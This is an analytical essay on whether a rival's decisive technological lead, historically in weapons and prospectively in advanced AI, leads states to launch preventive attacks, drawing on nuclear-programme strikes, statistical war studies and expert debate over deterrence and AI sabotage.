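A temporary lead can decide a war when the attacker can exploit it faster than the defender can respond, as Germany did against France in 1940. The two sides' armoured forces were roughly equal in size and quality, as The National Interest points out, but Germany had worked out how to combine tanks, aircraft and radio. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States caught up within a few years, but France fell in six weeks. At Ypres and Cambrai, the attackers ran out of the means to press their advantage while the defenders still had time to respond.

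### Who can copy

In his book, Horowitz uses his adoption-capacity theory to explain why some inventions spread and others do not. A state that wants to adopt a new way of fighting needs enough money to buy or build the equipment, and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit. He calls these requirements financial intensity and organisational capital.

Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, so most navies have preferred to counter them with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Nuclear weapons cost a lot at first but required less reorganisation. Many states that could afford them relied on an American alliance instead. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, but it is hard for an established group to adopt. Al-Qaeda adopted it, but the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had succeeded with other methods, never did.

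Early-warning radar shows how much organisation matters among states of similar wealth. Brow notes that the first designs were German, and Germany had the stronger scientific tradition, but Britain gained the advantage in the Battle of Britain.

Expensive inventions tend to favour states that are already powerful. Inventions that require armed forces to drastically change their doctrine and organisation can favour smaller, more nimble states, and Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, thinks this makes conflict more likely. Cheap drones fit the theory well. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used them along with other weapons against ships in the Red Sea. Langan Riekhof and Lin count this as a surprise to the international community.

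Organisational capital is difficult to measure. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups as a proxy for it, reasoning that older groups are more rigid. Critics in H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for international security scholars, object that size would be a better measure. If scholars cannot agree on how to measure it in past cases, governments will find it hard to predict which rival will copy an invention quickly.

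### Would a general technology be different?

Each of these weapons had a narrow range of uses, so the victim could concentrate on one problem. A general technology such as advanced AI might improve code-breaking, weapon design, planning and manufacturing at once. A rival that solved one problem would still face several others, and the leader might also find countermeasures faster than the rival.

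History partly supports this objection. Krepinevich regards all the military revolutions of the last two centuries as offshoots of the industrial and scientific revolutions. Industrial states used their general advantage to conquer or coerce much of the world in the nineteenth century, including far larger countries such as China. Artillery had given a similar advantage within Europe four centuries earlier. Rich rulers could afford the guns that broke castle walls, and used them to subdue weaker neighbours and their own nobles, which brought in revenue for more guns. A new kind of fortress restored the defender's advantage only in the sixteenth century.

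In most of these long periods of domination, the weaker states could not adopt the new technology. Industrialisation did not let Britain dominate Germany or the United States, which industrialised too. Japan began to modernise in earnest in 1868 and defeated Russia in 1905. A general technology also requires more reorganisation than a single weapon, and it usually spreads through trade. The five cases are therefore a poor guide to a lead that rivals cannot copy, but such a lead also has little precedent between states of similar wealth and skill. Whether AI would create such a lead depends partly on how quickly armed forces absorb it.

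### The cases that historians miss

Books about how armies adapt to surprise draw mostly on those that survived long enough to learn, which makes recovery look more common than it is. Finkel's list includes France in 1940 partly because the war went on without it and France later regained its independence. Such books are less likely to cover a small kingdom that disappeared after first facing cannon.

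Historians distort the record in the other direction by writing about weapons that caused a shock and seldom about the many that reached the battlefield and changed nothing. Tracy cites psychological research which found that people forecast badly partly because they rely on the most extreme past experiences. The study of surprise itself owes much to one traumatic case, Israel's experience in 1973, which Military Strategy Magazine credits with energising the scholarship on intelligence to which Handel belonged.

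Suppose that 100 new weapons each surprise an enemy. Sixty have little effect, 35 do serious damage before the victim adapts, and five destroy the victim. An author looking for lessons about recovery will choose cases from the 35 and conclude that armies usually adapt, while one looking for decisive weapons will choose from the five and warn of ruin. Neither could learn from those cases that the chance of destruction was 5%. Estimating it requires listing the new weapons before looking up what happened.

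## Data on power shifts and on attacks against weapons programmes

To avoid picking only the striking cases, statisticians who study war list pairs of states year by year, including the many years in which no war began, and check whether wars begin more often when one state in a pair is likely to decline. Their results conflict, partly because nobody has a direct record of what leaders expected.

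### Expected decline and the start of wars

Lemke's *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003) reports what he considered the first general test of that motive. He defined the motive so that he could count it, checked how often it was present when states fought, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. It was frequently present but had no consistent effect, which is possible because a motive that is common before wars may be just as common in years without war. A. J. P. Taylor's claim that the great powers' wars were all preventive could therefore be true even if fear of decline is a poor predictor of war.

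Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson reached a different conclusion in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015). They built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power, and used it to estimate the state's future chance of winning a war against another. When that chance rose, the other state became more likely to start a war against it, as Fearon's model predicts. If rising states were simply more aggressive, they would start the wars themselves.

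Bell and Johnson's measure is closer to the theory, since it concerns expected power. But scholars compute the forecast decades later, so it is only a proxy for what leaders believed at the time. Such a forecast for 2002 would have shown little of the rise in Iraqi power that American leaders feared. A statistically reliable effect can also be small in practice. If the risk of war between two states triples from 0.1% to 0.3% a year, peace is still far more likely than war.

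New technology is especially hard to capture in such data. Statistical studies of war commonly measure power with an index of population, urban population, iron and steel output, energy use, soldiers and military spending. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 hardly changed any of these figures. A forecast based on past trends also leaves out surprises, because leaders could have foreseen any shift it predicts. The studies therefore mostly cover gradual, visible changes in power, which Debs and Monteiro consider too slow to be dangerous.

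A poor measure can also hide a large effect. In a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 yearly observations of pairs of states, 2,000 involve a real fear of steep decline. The risk of war is 1% in those and 0.1% in the rest. The researcher's measure detects only half of the real cases and wrongly flags a tenth of the others.

| | Observations | Expected wars | Rate of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as steep decline | 10,800 | 20 | 0.18% |
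| Not flagged | 89,200 | 98 | 0.11% |

Fear of decline makes war ten times as likely in this example, but the researcher would see a rate of war only 1.7 times as high. With fewer observations, even that difference could disappear by chance. A null result like Lemke's is therefore weak evidence that fear of decline does not matter.

### Whether weapons that favour attack cause wars

Some technologies make it easier or harder for all states to attack, not just those that own them. According to offence-defence theory, war is more likely when conquest is easy, because states have more to gain from aggression and more reason to fear their neighbours. Van Evera's *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* found support for this in three case studies: Europe since 1789, the United States since 1789 and ancient China.

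Statistical tests have given offence-defence theory less support. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested whether the number of wars and lesser military disputes across the international system changed over time with the offence-defence balance. Their results cast doubt on the theory. Nilsson (2012), in *Offense–Defense Balance, War Duration, and the Security Dilemma*, tested the related claim that wars are short when attackers have the advantage, and found that the wars of 1817 to 1992 contradicted it. He concluded that weapons which favour attack should cause less arms racing and less fear than the theorists assume.

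The results depend heavily on how a researcher classifies each period. In 1914 most European generals believed that attackers had the advantage, but machine guns and trenches favoured the defender. The First World War therefore supports the theory if the researcher classifies the period by the generals' beliefs, and counts against it if the researcher uses the weapons instead. A single value for the whole world also hides differences between pairs of states, since an army that can easily cross a plain may be unable to invade an island.

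*The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* traces Van Evera's confidence to an earlier test in his dissertation, which he called "back-of-the-envelope". He acknowledged that measurement was difficult but thought the data would have to be very different to disconfirm the theory. That conclusion is hard to accept from a historical review, because a historian who already knows which periods were violent may be quicker to see an offensive advantage in them. The statistical tests also have measurement problems. Together, the studies do not justify predicting war merely because a new weapon favours attack.

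### Who attacks nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest historical parallel to an attack on a rival's technological breakthrough. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps collected all the cases they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it.

Attacks are rare, with 16 between 1942 and 2007, most of them during wars that had begun for other reasons. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi plants in the Gulf War of 1991. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime attacks since 1941, both by Israel. It evidently leaves out the American missile strikes on Iraqi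 plants in 1993 and 1998, which came between full-scale wars.

States have planned attacks more often than they have carried them out in peacetime. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes at least seven pairs of states before 2001, including the United States and China, in which one considered attacking the other's programme but held back. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. The Soviet Union asked for American help against a South African plant in the 1970s. Indira Gandhi approved an Indian raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then cancelled it at the last minute. The United States considered bombing North Korean facilities in 1994, before a diplomatic deal temporarily ended the crisis.

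A history of violent conflict between the two states is one of the main predictors in the 2010 article, with an estimated coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. The 95% range is roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so past violence very probably raises the risk, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the original data in 2020 and obtained the same figures, which confirms the arithmetic but not the judgments about which cases to include.

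States were also more likely to attack, or seriously plan to attack, when the target was highly autocratic or had foreign policy interests that diverged from their own. Fuhrmann notes that every state attacked before it had nuclear weapons was undemocratic, although several democracies had also considered or built a bomb. Regime type may matter less than this suggests, because Britain and France built their bombs as American allies, and few democracies that wanted a bomb had an enemy strong enough to stop them.

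In the working paper that preceded the article, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attacks. The case histories do not fit this well. Indian officials held back from attacking Kahuta partly because they expected condemnation, and American officials thought the military consequences of attacks in China and North Korea would be too severe. One possible explanation is that the ability to retaliate severely deters an attack but also makes a rival more threatening, so the two effects may cancel out in the statistics.

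Bas and Coe argue that earlier studies neglected how far a weapons programme had progressed. On their evidence, the programme's progress and the opposing state's intelligence about it explain most of what happened between the two states. In their model, an attacker waits until the bomb is close, yet Israel struck both Iraq and Syria years before either could have had one, probably because both targets were reactors that had not begun to operate. Bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material, so Israel's best chance to attack would end long before a bomb was ready.

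Newer data also count covert attacks. *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Horschig 2024) lists 70 attacks on nuclear programmes since 1942. Assassination was the most common method, ahead of airstrikes, sabotage and cyberattacks. Seven of the attacks came in the roughly two years after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, more than in any earlier two-year period, though better reporting may explain part of the increase. The list also includes cyberattacks in 2022 on national laboratories in the United States, which already had nuclear weapons, so not every attack listed was an attempt to stop a country from acquiring them.

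### Osirak, Syria and Stuxnet

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The reactor was under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, so using it secretly for weapons would have been difficult. Prime Minister Menachem Begin nevertheless said that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. France declined to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid.

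The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack pushed Iraq onto a slower and technically harder route to the bomb, but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Although that programme was grossly inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later. Horschig likewise argues that Iraq's own failings delayed the later programme more than the attack did.

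Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. In 1991 Dick Cheney, then the American secretary of defence, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the Gulf War easier. Nobody can know whether he was right, because that depends on what Saddam would have done with the reactor intact. But if Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq had no weapons programme in 1981, the raid gave Iraq a reason to secretly start the programme Israel had feared. Iraq's defeat in 1991 and the inspections that followed finally stopped it.

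Israel had better results in Syria, where in September 2007 it bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request that the United States bomb the reactor. He thought the mission militarily simple but expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning. Israel faced little blowback, as Syria did not retaliate and few governments condemned the attack. Syria bulldozed the remains of the site to hide it from inspectors, and is not thought to have built another reactor. Syria's silence probably helped Israel avoid condemnation, since Horschig (2024), in *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye*, found that the international response to such attacks depends on whether the target stays silent.

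Syria had one vital facility, relied on foreign suppliers and soon fell into civil war. A country with several plants and its own engineers is much harder to stop. American bombers often missed their targets in Iraq in 1991, and some plants survived because the United States did not know they existed. The peacetime attacks up to 2007 caused modest delays, and the wartime ones caused smaller delays. Early attacks worked best, but they are the hardest to justify because the attacker has the least evidence of an imminent threat at that stage.

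Sabotage avoids some of these drawbacks. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the control system showed operators normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Iran replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the time of the attack. Estimates of the delay range from almost none to about two years, and Iran's output of enriched uranium was soon growing again. Stuxnet did not start a war, and uncertainty about who was responsible probably made it easier for Iran not to retaliate openly. But it delayed the programme at most, and Iranian engineers could defend against the method once they knew about it.

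### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied, because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly and because Iran had spread its programme over many sites and could rebuild them with its own experts. The two countries did attack each other directly in April and October 2024. On June 13, 2025, Israel began 12 days of strikes on Iranian nuclear and military targets, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22.

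According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared to the IAEA but never let it inspect. The agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In October 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no repair or rebuilding at any damaged facility since June 2025 (Fakti, *IAEA: Iran not restoring destroyed nuclear sites*).

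It is much less clear how long the strikes delayed an Iranian bomb. Soon afterwards, a leaked preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon publicly claimed one to two years. Both estimates were made without an inspection of the sites. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% that a weapon needs. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's yardstick. Grossi said in July 2026 that the agency believed the uranium was still at the nuclear sites, but no inspector has been able to check.

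The attacks therefore ended inspectors' partial view of Iran's nuclear programme. Inspectors left Iran for their own safety at the end of June 2025. By mid-November they had visited the power station at Bushehr but none of the bombed sites. The IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, though this does not show that Iran has done so (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Grossi, the agency's head, expected inspectors to return under an interim deal between the United States and Iran.

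Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. Iran may have other reasons for refusing, but this one is an example of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspections that locate the uranium would also show an attacker where to strike.

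The motives for the attacks were mixed. The Israeli military called the June 2025 operation pre-emptive, but The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* points out that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's speech suggested a preventive rationale. "Preventive" is the better description, since Iran had no nuclear weapon to launch, and American intelligence had assessed in March 2025 that it was not building one. Israel also killed senior Iranian commanders, which served the wider aim of weakening Iran's armed forces. The timing was favourable too, because in 2024 Israel had damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. Still, the heavy attacks on enrichment plants make June 2025 a fairly clear case of prevention.

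The second war is harder to classify. It began on February 28, 2026, eight months after the first strikes, and its opening attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Donald Trump gave stopping an Iranian bomb as one of the main reasons. He had earlier claimed that the 2025 strikes had wiped out the nuclear programme, and if that was true, the new war had much less to prevent. The United States and Israel did bomb nuclear sites again, so Jacobin's *The Iran War Will Probably Increase Nuclear Weapons Globally* (2026) goes too far in calling the nuclear aim a pretext. But killing the head of state points to political aims as well, and counting the war simply as an attack on a weapons programme would overstate what fear of the bomb can explain.

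### Few targets, and almost none with nuclear weapons

There is less evidence than the number of attacks suggests. The attacks Fuhrmann describes on states without nuclear weapons involve only four programmes, in Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Iran, Israel and the United States all bombed Iraq's. Repeated raids on one country are not independent tests of a theory, and a rule that fits four programmes may fit them by chance.

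Secrecy also distorts the record. Governments rarely publish attack plans they abandoned, so the true share of plans carried out is probably lower than the share among known cases. Successful sabotage may also stay hidden, especially if the victim mistakes it for an accident.

Except in wars already under way, the attackers were usually much stronger than their targets. Few of the states that even considered an attack were weak. Fuhrmann gives the example of Zambia, which might have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s but had little hope of destroying South Africa's nuclear plants. The data therefore show how strong states respond when a weaker enemy tries to catch up, but provide little evidence about how two states of similar strength would behave.

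The data are least informative about attacks on a nuclear-armed rival, the case that matters for proposals to sabotage AI projects in the United States or China. The United States debated attacking the Soviet Union in 1950, and the Soviet Union threatened China in 1969, but neither episode led to an attack. Libya looked for partners to bomb Israel's Dimona reactor after the Osirak raid but found none. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991, but it was already at war with an American-led coalition, and the missiles landed nowhere near the reactor.

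## Expert arguments over an AI breakthrough and preventive attack

No government has yet faced a rival that seemed close to a decisive lead in AI, so experts argue from what they know about the technology, military operations and how leaders behave. The argument that an AI breakthrough could provoke a preventive attack has five steps, and each raises a question about facts and another about what leaders believe.

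| Step | Question of fact | Question of belief |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress jumps | Can AI speed up AI research enough to keep accelerating? | Do leaders take this possibility seriously? |
| One state holds the lead | Can rivals copy or steal the leader's systems? | Does the state that is behind expect to catch up? |
| The lead becomes military power | Can AI defeat a nuclear deterrent? | Does the threatened state trust its own deterrent? |
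| Rivals see it coming | What can their spies find out? | Do their leaders believe the warning? |
| Rivals attack | Would an attack delay the leader for long enough? | How much retaliation do the attackers expect? |

Leaders act on their beliefs, so a false belief can be enough to start a war. In the one-period bargaining example, war was worth 6 to the declining state, and peace was worth at most 3.7 if its rival's weapon was about to appear. If peace is worth 7 when no weapon is coming, the declining state does best to attack once it thinks the weapon is more than about 30% likely, whether or not the weapon exists. If each side lost 2 by fighting instead of 1, the state would have to be about 83% sure. Much of the expert debate is about how much nuclear powers would lose by fighting and how sure a government could become that a rival's weapon was coming.

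### Whether AI progress could jump

According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the statistician I. J. Good discussed an intelligence explosion in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) outline how such an explosion might happen with present methods. AI systems would help design and produce chips as well as write AI software, and success would attract investment that pays for more chips. They think the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this.

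Faster research does not guarantee an explosion, because discoveries may get harder to make. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes 12 months, each doubling makes research twice as fast, and each new doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. The second doubling then takes 9 months and the third less than 7. Six doublings take a little over three years, compared with six years at a constant pace. If each new doubling instead needs three times as much research, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even as AI does more of the work.

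Much of the disagreement is about which of these cases is closer to the truth. Measurement could eventually settle this factual question, and opinion surveys are a poor substitute. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues cite this result but call future AI development highly uncertain. They say David Thorstad's paper "Against the singularity hypothesis" may be among the strongest arguments on the other side.

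An acceleration would not necessarily come as a surprise. Oscar Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that a sudden jump, such as one from a big improvement in algorithms, would be unexpected given the fairly steady trend so far. If he is right, a large shift in power is more likely to build up over months or years than to happen overnight.

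### Whether one state would hold the lead

When progress accelerates, a rival that stays a fixed time behind the leader faces a growing gap in capability, even if it never slows down. If the rival follows the accelerating path in the example six months behind, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's at first and about 3.5 times as capable by the sixth doubling. This assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader.

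Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect a smaller gap in their contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. They think the major powers will reach each milestone too close together for any of them to reshape the international order before the others catch up, and that export controls won't be enough to prevent this. They also argue that a leading power that doesn't know how long its lead will last has less reason to do anything drastic with it.

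Theft could also keep the gap small. China might steal the weights of American models (the numbers that make up a trained system) even when an intelligence explosion was well advanced. However, Delaney points out that China has less computing power, so it might be unable to compete even with identical models. Ideas are easier to steal than chips, so how long an American lead could last depends heavily on how much computing power the accelerating research needs, the same unknown as in the previous step.

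### Whether a lead would defeat nuclear deterrence

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might bring a first-mover advantage by suddenly producing a "decisive wonder weapon", The Washington Times (2025) reported. Such a weapon would be decisive against a nuclear power only if it removed that power's ability to retaliate. Hopes and fears centre on finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, and on shooting down any missiles that survive an attack.

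*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog essay, argues that AI could favour the attacker. Satellites and AI image analysis could locate most mobile launchers even after a state had dispersed them. More accurate missiles could carry very small warheads and might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which would make leaders more willing to consider an attack. The defender could dig tunnels and build decoys fairly quickly, but the attacker's AI might find ways round them faster.

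Finding most of the launchers would not be enough to prevent retaliation. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, its chance of destroying them all would be only 13%. If a missile defence also stopped nine out of ten of the survivors, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation would rise to 82%. A first strike and a missile defence are therefore much more dangerous together than either is alone, but the attacker would still run an 18% risk of a nuclear explosion on its territory. These figures assume that each failure is independent. In practice, one unnoticed flaw in the attack could leave a whole class of weapons intact.

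James Fearon, whose 1995 model explains why states might fight over a coming shift in power, doubts that AGI would cause such a shift between nuclear powers. In his chapter of the 2025 collection, he argues that an attacker could not estimate its chance of success with any confidence. Destroying submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons stores at once takes thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. He draws on Edward Geist, who argues in his work on AI and nuclear war that combining the data from so many sensors may be impossible for any computer, and that defenders can use decoys to make the problem as hard as they like.

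The defender has other options, most of which do not require AGI:

- It can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks more thoroughly. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable them only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.
- If AI made the oceans transparent, it could keep missile submarines in large lakes. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion of Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.
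- It can get round a missile defence with missiles that change course unpredictably, with underwater drones, or with bombs smuggled into the enemy's country in advance. Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defence.

This argument is weakest on timing. Fearon expects a threatened state to restore its deterrent, but says the speed and success of its response would depend on politics and organisation. A state that noticed the threat late, or not at all, might be vulnerable for a while. Some of the remedies are also dangerous, above all hiding nuclear weapons in a rival's cities.

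Rendall and colleagues object that superintelligence is not improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. They cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who credit such a system with powers traditionally ascribed to gods, and they compare humans who speculate about its limits to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's reply to this kind of argument is that if AI might do anything physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere, and it makes no sense to race for such power because nobody could trust even their own government with it. That is a good argument against using unlimited AI as a reason to race, but it does not show that AI will have the limits he expects. His case is strongest for AI that analyses information much better than people do, and weakest for a system that invents weapons nobody has thought of.

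Fearon argues that even a very large advantage in conventional forces would not let a state conquer a nuclear power. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and thousands fewer nuclear warheads than the United States, but still has enough to make an invasion too dangerous. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can hold out against a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. A state with a big lead in AI might still win on matters that its rival cares less about. Fearon says better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

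He guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers on land, because attackers have to move across open ground and better surveillance exposes them. The exception would be a state that could break into its enemy's military networks while keeping its own secure. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also predicts that moving first in war will bring a smaller advantage than people tend to assume, since modern armies are used to adapting under pressure and AI would face the same obstacles that make quick victories between great powers rare today.

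Experts thus disagree partly about what counts as a decisive strategic advantage. If Fearon is right, an AI lead is unlikely to let one nuclear power safely disarm or invade another. It could still let the leader win regional wars and become far richer, which a rival might find intolerable.

### What a rival could detect

Delaney expects China to know a lot about American AI. It has strong reasons to watch closely, its intelligence services are capable, and American AI projects probably won't be secure enough to keep them out. But he sees two ways China could still be surprised. Many influential people in China doubt that large language models, the type of system behind today's chatbots, will ever lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might be working on other designs when American models start to improve rapidly. China could also have accurate information about the models and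 still fail to predict their effects, because it is much easier to steal a technical report than to forecast what an unprecedented technology will do.

A nuclear programme has stages that observers can recognise, such as the first operation of a reactor, which gave Israel a deadline for bombing Osirak. AI research has no equivalent. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are often imprecise. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this is a reason to doubt that anyone would attack, because intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war and there is no obvious threshold at which to launch one.

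Delaney agrees that the threshold is unclear. Even the point at which AI begins to improve itself is fuzzy, and the United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs so gradually that China never had a clear moment to intervene. But he thinks an unclear threshold can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which actions by its aircraft would lead a NATO country to shoot them down, and this uncertainty makes Russia more careful.

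If AI improves too fast, rivals may not notice until it is too late to attack, but if it improves slowly enough for them to keep up, they have no need to. Delaney thinks an intelligence explosion between these extremes, lasting months to years, would probably give China time to respond. An explosion of that length would give rivals the partial warning that makes preventive attack most tempting.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

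Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that if one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence first, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. The expectation of attack could keep the peace by deterring every great power from trying, a condition they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They think something close to MAIM already exists, and they want governments to stabilise it by making clear how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

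Their proposal resembles the peaceful case in Debs and Monteiro's model, where a rival can see any decision to build. Secrecy in that model leads to mistaken attacks, so MAIM's ability to keep the peace would depend largely on how well rivals can observe each other.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear condition in which each side could destroy the other after being attacked. Delaney says that Hendrycks and a co-author, Adam Khoja, have since replied to critics that the analogy was loose. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a state must act before its rival has harmed anyone, based on its own estimate of what the rival is about to achieve.

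Critics at RAND also doubt that either side could carry out the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that China's long-range missiles apparently cannot deliver a strike that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear. But he thinks computing power is currently centralised enough to sabotage fairly easily. The United States could move its data centres underground or spread its training runs over many sites, but the time and money required would slow its AI development anyway.

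Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the 2025 collection, describes a trade-off that every attacker would face. An attack big enough to cripple the American AI industry would be obvious and would risk nuclear retaliation, while one small enough to deny might do little damage. Even a little damage could be worth more than in past attacks on weapons programmes, because a six-month delay hardly matters to a nuclear programme that will take ten years but could cancel a six-month lead in AI. Mueller also thinks that a state losing the race might accept retaliation in kind, because it would be sacrificing a weaker AI industry to damage a stronger one.

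Some sabotage would require few resources. China might plant malicious code in an American training run, or claim to have done so, and the United States might then be afraid to trust its own models with military work. Even a false claim could have this effect.

Delaney puts numbers on the argument, taking China as the attacker for simplicity:

| Premise | His estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | about 70% |
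| If so, Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

He multiplies the three to get a chance of about 25% that MAIM will restrain the United States. The three numbers are his personal judgments. Lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the result to 15%, and raising each by ten would increase it to 39%. The first two also imply a 42% chance of damaging Chinese attacks, and all three together imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. These risks are more alarming, but he does not dwell on them.

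Two of his three premises are mainly about how leaders think. He doubts that the Chinese establishment will easily take forecasts of total American dominance seriously. He thinks the United States would prefer a negotiated settlement to a nuclear war, particularly if China also agreed not to race, but hawks might see such a settlement as surrender. Americans might also think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. China could then attack, expecting the United States to give way, while the United States carried on, expecting China to stop.

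### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach a calmer conclusion in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper. They rate the probability of war as low in absolute terms, because an attack becomes likely only if a government holds several expectations about AGI at once and also thinks that attacking is worth the risk. They list the variables that create pressure for preventive war and apply them to three scenarios. As quoted in Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, they find the odds of attack highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first.

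Delaney's 42% includes cyberattacks and secret sabotage, as long as they cause enough delay, whereas Burdette and Demelash are concerned with war. Stuxnet damaged Iran's nuclear programme without starting a war. The two forecasts are therefore compatible if rivals sabotage each other's AI projects without escalating to war.

Burdette and Demelash also think that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this finding. It makes sense because a state with AGI knows that the technology works and what it can do, and might use it to reduce its losses in an attack. A state that is behind would have to risk war over something it had never seen. But American leaders knew what the atomic bomb could do and still did not attack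 the Soviet Union to preserve their monopoly, which is a reason not to rely too much on this logic.

Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not stop the programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless research.

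They still worry, because states have accepted a serious risk of nuclear war before. The United States did so in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. That would remove their first reason for doubt, since leaders could hardly keep dismissing something they could see happening. Their view suggests that the risk is low now but could rise steeply if AI research began to accelerate.

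Taiwan is another concern because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. AI competition might make a crisis there more likely to turn into war, and Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun. Most attacks on nuclear facilities came in wars that had started for other reasons, and the same may be true of attacks on AI facilities. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but it was already at war with the United States and was not trying to stop a breakthrough.

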